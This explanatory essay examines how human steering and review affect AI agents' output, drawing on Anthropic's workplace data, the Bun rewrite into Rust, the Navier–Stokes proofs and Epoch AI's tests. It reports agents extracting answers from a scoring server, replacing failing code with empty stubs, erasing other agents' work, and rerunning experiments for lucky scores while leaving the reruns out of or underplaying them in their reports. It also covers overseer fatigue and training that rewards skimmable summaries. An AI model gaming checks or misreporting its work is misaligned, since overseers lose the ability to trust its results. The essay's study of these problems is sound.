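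To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month in which they had at least five agent sessions. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code after they started using agents. But the starting dates were not randomly assigned, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, and some engineers may have adopted agents just as they began a project that needed a lot of new code.

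Engineers were about as likely to delete or revert an agent's code as their own. The comparison used code that the same person committed in the same month and directory, and one measure was the share deleted within 90 days. This is good evidence that agents' code lasted as long as people's, though engineers may have kept the hardest parts for themselves. It does not show whether the overall revert rate changed as output grew. Even at a constant rate, five times as many commits would mean five times as many to undo. Engineers also had a chance to check or change the agents' code before committing it, so its survival is weak evidence of what the agents would have produced alone.

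Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the paper and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was expected to go public as soon as November. Anthropic released only summary figures, so nobody outside the company can check the results.

### More than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, counting each token as 0.75 words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Non-technical employees would need about half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the weekly figures by department, from 12 hours in marketing and communications to 43 in finance and accounting. The figure for engineering and research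 is 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would therefore get through about 9% of the output. Much of the rest, such as routine logs or code that automatic tests can check, probably doesn't need to be read. But someone has to decide which 9% to read, and the agents are little help with that. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. Hochstein thinks this happens because agents don't know enough about what the engineer is doing to judge when an interruption is worthwhile.

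Employees have started building tools to manage the flow, including agents that sort other agents' requests and agents that review other agents' work. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions, which vary in length, and an AI classifier estimated it from 2,000 one-line session summaries. Employees also wrote down more of their guidance in advance, and the number of standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

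Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out, however, that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, and an employee who runs several agents to always have something ready to review may be working very efficiently even though most of them are waiting.

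### How many agents one person can serve

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. Each cycle takes 25 minutes, so one person can serve five agents in turn without making any of them wait for its turn. In general, if a run takes R minutes and the attention takes A minutes, one person can serve

n = (R + A) / A

agents before a queue forms.

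| Length of run | Attention needed | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 9 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 25 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1.2 |

Longer agent runs help only if the attention they require from a person grows more slowly than their length. If an agent works six times as long but produces six times as much to review, the person is no better off.

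Five is also an upper limit, because it assumes perfect timing and a person who does nothing else all day. If run and review times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing models, each agent will wait about six minutes for its turn. The person will still be idle 20% of the time, because sometimes all five agents are running at once. The person also needs time to remember what each agent was working on, and one extra minute per review lowers the limit to four agents.

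With 20 agents, the person would need 100 minutes to attend to them all. Each agent would then run for 20 minutes out of every 100 and spend the other 80 waiting or getting attention, which would match Anthropic's 80%. But a person with only one agent would produce the same figure by checking on it 80 minutes after it stops. The first person is overloaded, while the second may have been in meetings, so the 80% alone doesn't show whether a person has too many agents to keep up with.

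### One steered attempt or five unsteered ones

An agent that spends 80% of a session waiting could have made five attempts in that time if nobody had steered it. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of its attempts when left alone, and steering raises this to 60%. If the five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

Steering doubles the success rate of each attempt, but making several unsteered attempts still works better. Even three would have a 66% chance of success, slightly better than one steered attempt.

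This works only if something can reliably pick out the successful attempt. Without a checker, the user has to pick one of the five results at random, which succeeds 30% of the time, far less often than steering.

Most real checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose a checker accepts every right result but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from whatever it accepts. The chance of ending up with a right result is

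[0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)] × [1 − (0.7(1 − f))⁵]

The first part is the chance that an accepted result is right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts a result.

| Share of wrong results the checker accepts | Success with five unsteered attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 46% |
| All (no useful check) | 30% |

Steering becomes the better choice once the checker accepts more than about 26% of wrong results. Extra attempts cannot make up for a bad checker, because the agent would keep producing wrong results for it to accept. If the checker accepts 25% of wrong results, even unlimited attempts would raise the success rate only from 61% to 63%.

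Real agents can do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes they don't try to exploit the checker. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, agents with unlimited submissions learned to extract correct answers from the scoring server. A longer search gives an agent more chances to find such tricks.

The attempts may also fail for the same reason. If the agent always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the others, five attempts are no better than one, however good the checker is. If it has a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, five attempts with a perfect checker succeed 69% of the time, compared with 83% if it had a 30% chance on every task. CentaurEval's results suggest that attempts often fail together on hard problems. The AI alone solved 0.67% of them in one try, so ten independent tries should have solved about 6.5%, but ten tries solved only 3.11%.

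Letting agents run without steering can increase the demand for human attention if a person has to check the results. With 20 agents, a person who spends five minutes steering each task can get through 12 tasks an hour, of which about seven succeed. Without steering, the same agents could run continuously and make 60 attempts an hour, or five at each of 12 tasks. With a perfect automatic checker, ten of the 12 tasks would succeed. A person checking all 60 results instead would have one minute for each. That may be enough to look at a chart, but few people could tell in a minute whether a large code change is safe.

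### When review becomes the bottleneck

Data from software companies suggest that something like this is already happening. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of coding, project management and meetings at 718 firms up to March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding agents with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 23%.

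The firms did not complete significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and projects that firms marked as finished in their project software, and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become longer, which could have hidden a gain.

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The extra revisions suggest that reviewers were finding real problems, although they may just have been stricter with code they knew an AI had written. If the problems were real, a firm that dropped its reviews would release more software but also more faults. Chen and Stratton's data included no firms that released agents' code without review, so it cannot show how much the reviews helped.

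A May 2026 working paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found an even larger gap among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autonomous agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, according to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026). The two estimates of extra code differ partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had adopted agents, including people who used them little. Both studies are reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits, because commits measure code at an early stage of production.

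Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves. AI could review code well enough that people don't have to, or write code that needs fewer revisions.

### The case for designing agents around people

Some researchers think the more serious problem is that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating harm. Plans and tool calls arrive faster than the user can follow, and after many approvals the user stops reading closely. Users also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skills they would need to spot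 a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Better summaries and fewer interruptions would then look like progress but make errors harder to catch.

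Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions in batches, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure what share of wrong answers reviewers catch. That share is an input to the override formula, and most workplaces don't know it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees.

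They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise before the whole plan is clear. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of automation, from people's own accounts, or from tasks such as essay writing. No experiment they describe follows people who supervise agents for months and compares their skills with those of similar people who don't. Their claim that people approve actions inattentively has somewhat firmer support, since Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests.

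Fewer people may also acquire the skills. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people with that judgement.

Another proposal is for people to review an agent's work partway through a project instead of waiting until the end. A reviewer who sees only the finished work can check whether it meets a target, but exploratory research often has no target. An agent may follow one line of inquiry and drop five others, and an early wrong assumption can spoil everything that depends on it. If an agent makes that mistake in the second hour of a 40-hour run, about one hour of work is lost if a reviewer catches it in the third hour, and about 38 if the reviewer catches it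 at the end. Supporters want tools that show the researcher which paths the agent considered and where it made its main choices.

The timing of guidance matters as well as the amount. Researchers in Anthropic's April project made their agents worse by prescribing a workflow, and a person who steps in at every decision could also make them worse. The case for guiding agents during the work also depends on the expert being able to recognise a bad direction, but several directions that those researchers expected to fail turned out well.

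Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, think the technology itself could develop differently. They argue that too much AI research aims to replace people and too little aims to make people and AI work well together. They propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties in a form that people could work with directly. They imagine coding agents that had learned to write only the machine instructions that computers run, instead of source code. Software engineers could then use or reject a program but could hardly improve it. They believe AI in many other professions is now in a similar position, because developers have far fewer records of how lawyers or doctors reach a result than of how programmers do.

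They also want agents fast enough for real-time work, since you can't have a conversation with someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question. The two proposals have opposite effects on how many agents a person can oversee. An agent whose work is easier to follow needs less attention, and halving the five minutes in the earlier example raises the limit from five agents to nine. Faster agents lower the limit, and at one minute per run a person can barely keep up with one. Speed would help an expert concentrate on a single hard problem but wouldn't help one oversee many agents.

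Unger and Narayanan present a research agenda and do not test whether such agents would do better. Their white-box agents could also speed up automation. They acknowledge that companies are already recording how people work in order to train agents to replace them.

### The case for fewer interventions

The opposing view is that people should step in less and focus on defining the task and building the checks. In April 2026 an Anthropic engineer assigned Claude a persistent class of API errors (failed requests from one program to another). The State of AI reports that Claude, working by itself, released over 800 fixes and made the errors a thousand times rarer. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest internal engineering tasks also rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

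The 800 fixes show how much an agent can do when the results are easy to measure. Reviewing each fix for five minutes would have taken a person about 67 hours, and the error rate showed whether the fixes worked overall. However, the error rate would not have revealed a fix that stopped the errors but caused a different fault elsewhere. Anthropic also chose to publicise this case, and there was no comparison run in which an engineer guided the work. The rise to 76% is weaker evidence for autonomy, because it does not show how much help people gave.

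Anthropic's August experiment is still the best controlled evidence for leaving agents alone. Researchers' starting ideas made no clear difference to the agents' results. The experiment used hidden tests and several benchmarks to guard against false successes, so it belongs in or near the top row of the table above, where extra attempts help more than advice does.

Many tasks have no such tests, and writing them also takes expert time. An expert with ten hours for a project could either answer an agent's questions or write better tests before it starts. An experiment could compare these approaches with the same agent, expert hours and computing budget, and have other experts judge the results without knowing which approach produced them. If writing tests produced better results, the expert would still have improved on the agent's unaided work, but without having to keep pace with it.

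## Case reports from software, mathematics and machine-learning research

On real projects, experts usually write checks for the agents' work and also guide the agents during it. Some have published detailed accounts of how they did this. These projects are much larger than the tasks in most experiments, but each was done only once, so we don't know what the agents would have produced without the expert.

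### Translating Bun into Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. His team repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, automatically catches many of these errors before a program can run. In May 2026, Sumner spent 11 days supervising a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 as it translated all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

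Sumner began directing the agents before they wrote any code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents documented how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

One agent translated each file. Two others looked for reasons why the new code was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were running at once. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring their output. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand:

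- About two minutes into the full run, agents started using version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands.
- When he asked for code that would compile (pass Rust's automatic checks), the agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours both habits had stopped.
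- Some tests used so much memory and disk space that the computer crashed. He limited the memory and processing power they could use, though the crashes did not stop completely.

Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that worked with both the old and new versions. The agents fixed failures until every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests had run, since skipped tests would also show no failures, and then accepted the new code.

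The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check always runs in Zig, but Rust removes it from the finished program, along with any code inside it. That removal broke a feature only in the version users received. The tests, the AI reviewers and Sumner had all missed these faults.

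The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found its version number in his copy.

Nobody ran the same agents without Sumner, so we can't tell which of his corrections were necessary. The empty functions would probably have failed tests later, and the agents might then have replaced them with extra work. The agents that erased one another's work could have stalled the project, but another agent might have proposed the same ban.

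Sumner did not report his hours. If he worked 12 hours a day for 11 days, his 132 hours would have cost $19,800 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. His steering would then have paid for itself if the AI usage would have cost about 12% more without it. An expert's time costs far more than one agent's, but it is a small part of the total cost when 64 agents are running.

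If all 64 agents had run around the clock, 132 hours would have given Sumner less than half a minute per hour of agent work. He could supervise so many because one change to the instructions affected all of them. This probably took unusual skill. Willison called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, partly by translating another program by hand. The task also suited agents because the old program and its tests defined what the new one should do.

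### Two approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, reached the result in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

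OpenAI's staff steered the agents at several points. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other famous problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received this help.

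Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But according to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so staff mainly decided where to use the agents and what to share among them. A program could probably have done some of this. OpenAI does not report how similar groups of agents did without the shared insights, so we don't know whether the steering was necessary. Staff time was probably a minor expense, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

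About a year earlier, according to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had taken up an approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It uses the outside force, which most experts had considered unimportant, to make the equations blow up. With help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge made slow progress until 15 August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the arguments contained "significant AI input" and that the pair had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form.

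Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that Buckmaster has questioned whether the pair's private sessions with Codex influenced OpenAI's proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is stronger than a proof of blow-up with a smooth force, because a force of zero is smooth. Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

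Buckmaster and Alpöge's stronger result does not show that closer human involvement works better. They finished more than two months later, when OpenAI's proof was already public. The two projects also used different models and amounts of computing power, and the number of hours the pair worked is unknown.

The best comparison is on a simpler problem, the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI says its agents solved it in early September, in about 50 hours. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released their proof in November, again with heavy AI assistance. The agents therefore finished first, with little human involvement, but the mathematicians also wrote a proof that people can read, which Tao ranks as the best understood of the November results.

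The most valuable human hint in these cases was probably the choice of approach. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed their approach before Buckmaster and Alpöge brought in language models. The Euler solution was also a useful hint for OpenAI's agents, but other agents had found it and people only passed it on. Neither OpenAI nor Tao describes a hint that misled the AI. This is weak evidence that bad hints are rare, because people announcing a proof have little reason to list suggestions that wasted time.

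### When people verify and explain

Mathematicians might leave a discovery entirely to an AI, and then verify, simplify and clarify its proof. If the AI's argument was already correct, the AI solved the problem alone and people made the solution easier to understand. If they had to repair the argument, the result is a hybrid. Outsiders would need the AI's original output and the full list of prompts to tell which it was. They would also need to know how many problems the mathematicians had tried, since a success on the first would be much more impressive than one on the fiftieth.

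Simplifying a correct proof does not raise a score that measures only correctness, but it can matter a great deal to mathematicians. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof two weeks after its release. Days before the announcement, Tao had warned that a company could solve a problem through a huge private search and add almost nothing to mathematics, as eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his argument.

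Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, another of the November results, is an extreme case. He generated it with an internal AI model, and it exists only as an enormous Lean file. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to extract the main ideas. So even when an AI finds a correct proof by itself, people can improve on the AI alone if the goal includes understanding why the result is true.

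### Research questions that agents failed to answer

AI agents have been less successful at open-ended machine-learning research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers, so that agents could not find the answers online. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The first was whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

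Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6, as they would a submission to a leading conference. They gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering for the research, including literature searches, repairs to faulty rented machines and hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. Nobody gave advice about the research itself. Both papers failed despite the extra day, and reviewers still found them hard to read.

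Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes. Their study had no steered arm, so the last column is a prediction:

| Failure mode | Example | Could an expert fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Probably, by specifying the evidence needed |
| Uncreative responses to flaws | Added caveats instead of redesigning experiments | Only with a better idea |
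| Failure to back out of dead ends | Rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then never tried a new one | Probably, by telling the agent to start again |
| Poor awareness of resources | Left more than half of the AI budget unspent | Yes, by planning the budget |
| Drifting from instructions | Exceeded the page limit | Yes, with reminders |

A program could handle part of the last two problems, but a simple one may not be enough. In a second test, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol and used a program to restart the agent whenever it stopped too early. The agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The agent would have needed an expert's help to divide the budget between the two stages.

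An expert could also help the agent decide which criticisms matter most. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by qualifying their claims, although they needed better experiments. David Africa, who co-wrote the personality paper, observed that the agent's ideas "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

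The agents probably needed less help at the start. Both sets of authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so suggesting those ideas might have added little, as in Anthropic's August experiment. The agents did worst after their first ideas failed, and the agents in Anthropic's experiment got no human help at that stage.

These are only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own methods, which they had spent months developing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. But they published the reviews, and many of the criticisms, such as that the datasets were small, don't depend on which method a reviewer prefers.

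### A test in which even the answer was not enough

The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train language models, a task with a numerical score (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model received 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

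Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its approach slowed training. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for training time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out of its report. A person therefore had to check the results before anyone could rely on them.

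Epoch AI did not test an expert who guided the agents during the work, but in some of its other runs the agents had a very strong hint. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data, and the researchers gave Fable 5 the original paper. Astra achieved the best score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. None of these agents matched the human result.

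An agent with a good idea may still need help making it work. An expert might have told Fable 5.1 that the early failures were normal, or found the mistake that caused them. The test covers only one method, so it does not show how often agents have this problem.

Agents also fall short on more ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. An expert could improve on that, but the score doesn't measure by how much.

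### Why mathematics and machine learning look so different

Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successes, which a proof checker does almost perfectly. If 10,000 agents each make one attempt at a proof, with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, ten will succeed on average, and the checker can find them without anyone reading the failures.

Now suppose the output is a research paper and the reviewer wrongly accepts only 1% of bad papers. The 10,000 attempts will still produce ten good papers on average, but the reviewer will also accept about 100 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted papers will be good. Extra attempts therefore help much less in a field that relies on judgement, and an expert who raises the quality of each attempt is more valuable there.

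Proof checkers such as Lean can also help agents during the work by showing which step of a proof failed. But an unsuccessful training experiment may mean that the idea is bad, the code has a mistake or the agent chose the wrong settings. Fable 5.1 had to choose among such explanations when it abandoned the human method.

A numerical score is useful only if it is reliable. Epoch AI's task had a numerical score, but random variation made useless changes look like improvements. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to speed up the training of a small image-recognition model, where the researchers measured each solution by running it 200 times. Fable introduced new ideas, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments to existing ones. Machine-learning research can therefore look more like mathematics when measurements are precise and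 take little compute.

Some of the contrast comes from how these cases were chosen and funded. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. Epoch AI, like Kirgis and colleagues, chose its questions in advance and reported the failures. OpenAI also spent millions of dollars and used a stronger model, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 of AI usage. A fair comparison between the fields would need similar budgets and the same model.

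Even in mathematics, where software can check proofs, people still have to choose problems worth solving and confirm that the formal statements match them. Torres reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called AI companies' focus on benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the field's goals.

Researchers could add expert guidance to the design that Kirgis and colleagues used. One group of agents would work alone, and another would get an hour of help a day from a researcher who knows the field but has not seen the unpublished paper. Six hours of help at $150 an hour would cost $900, so the agents working alone should get an extra $900 of AI usage. The original authors could then grade both sets of papers without knowing which agents had received help.
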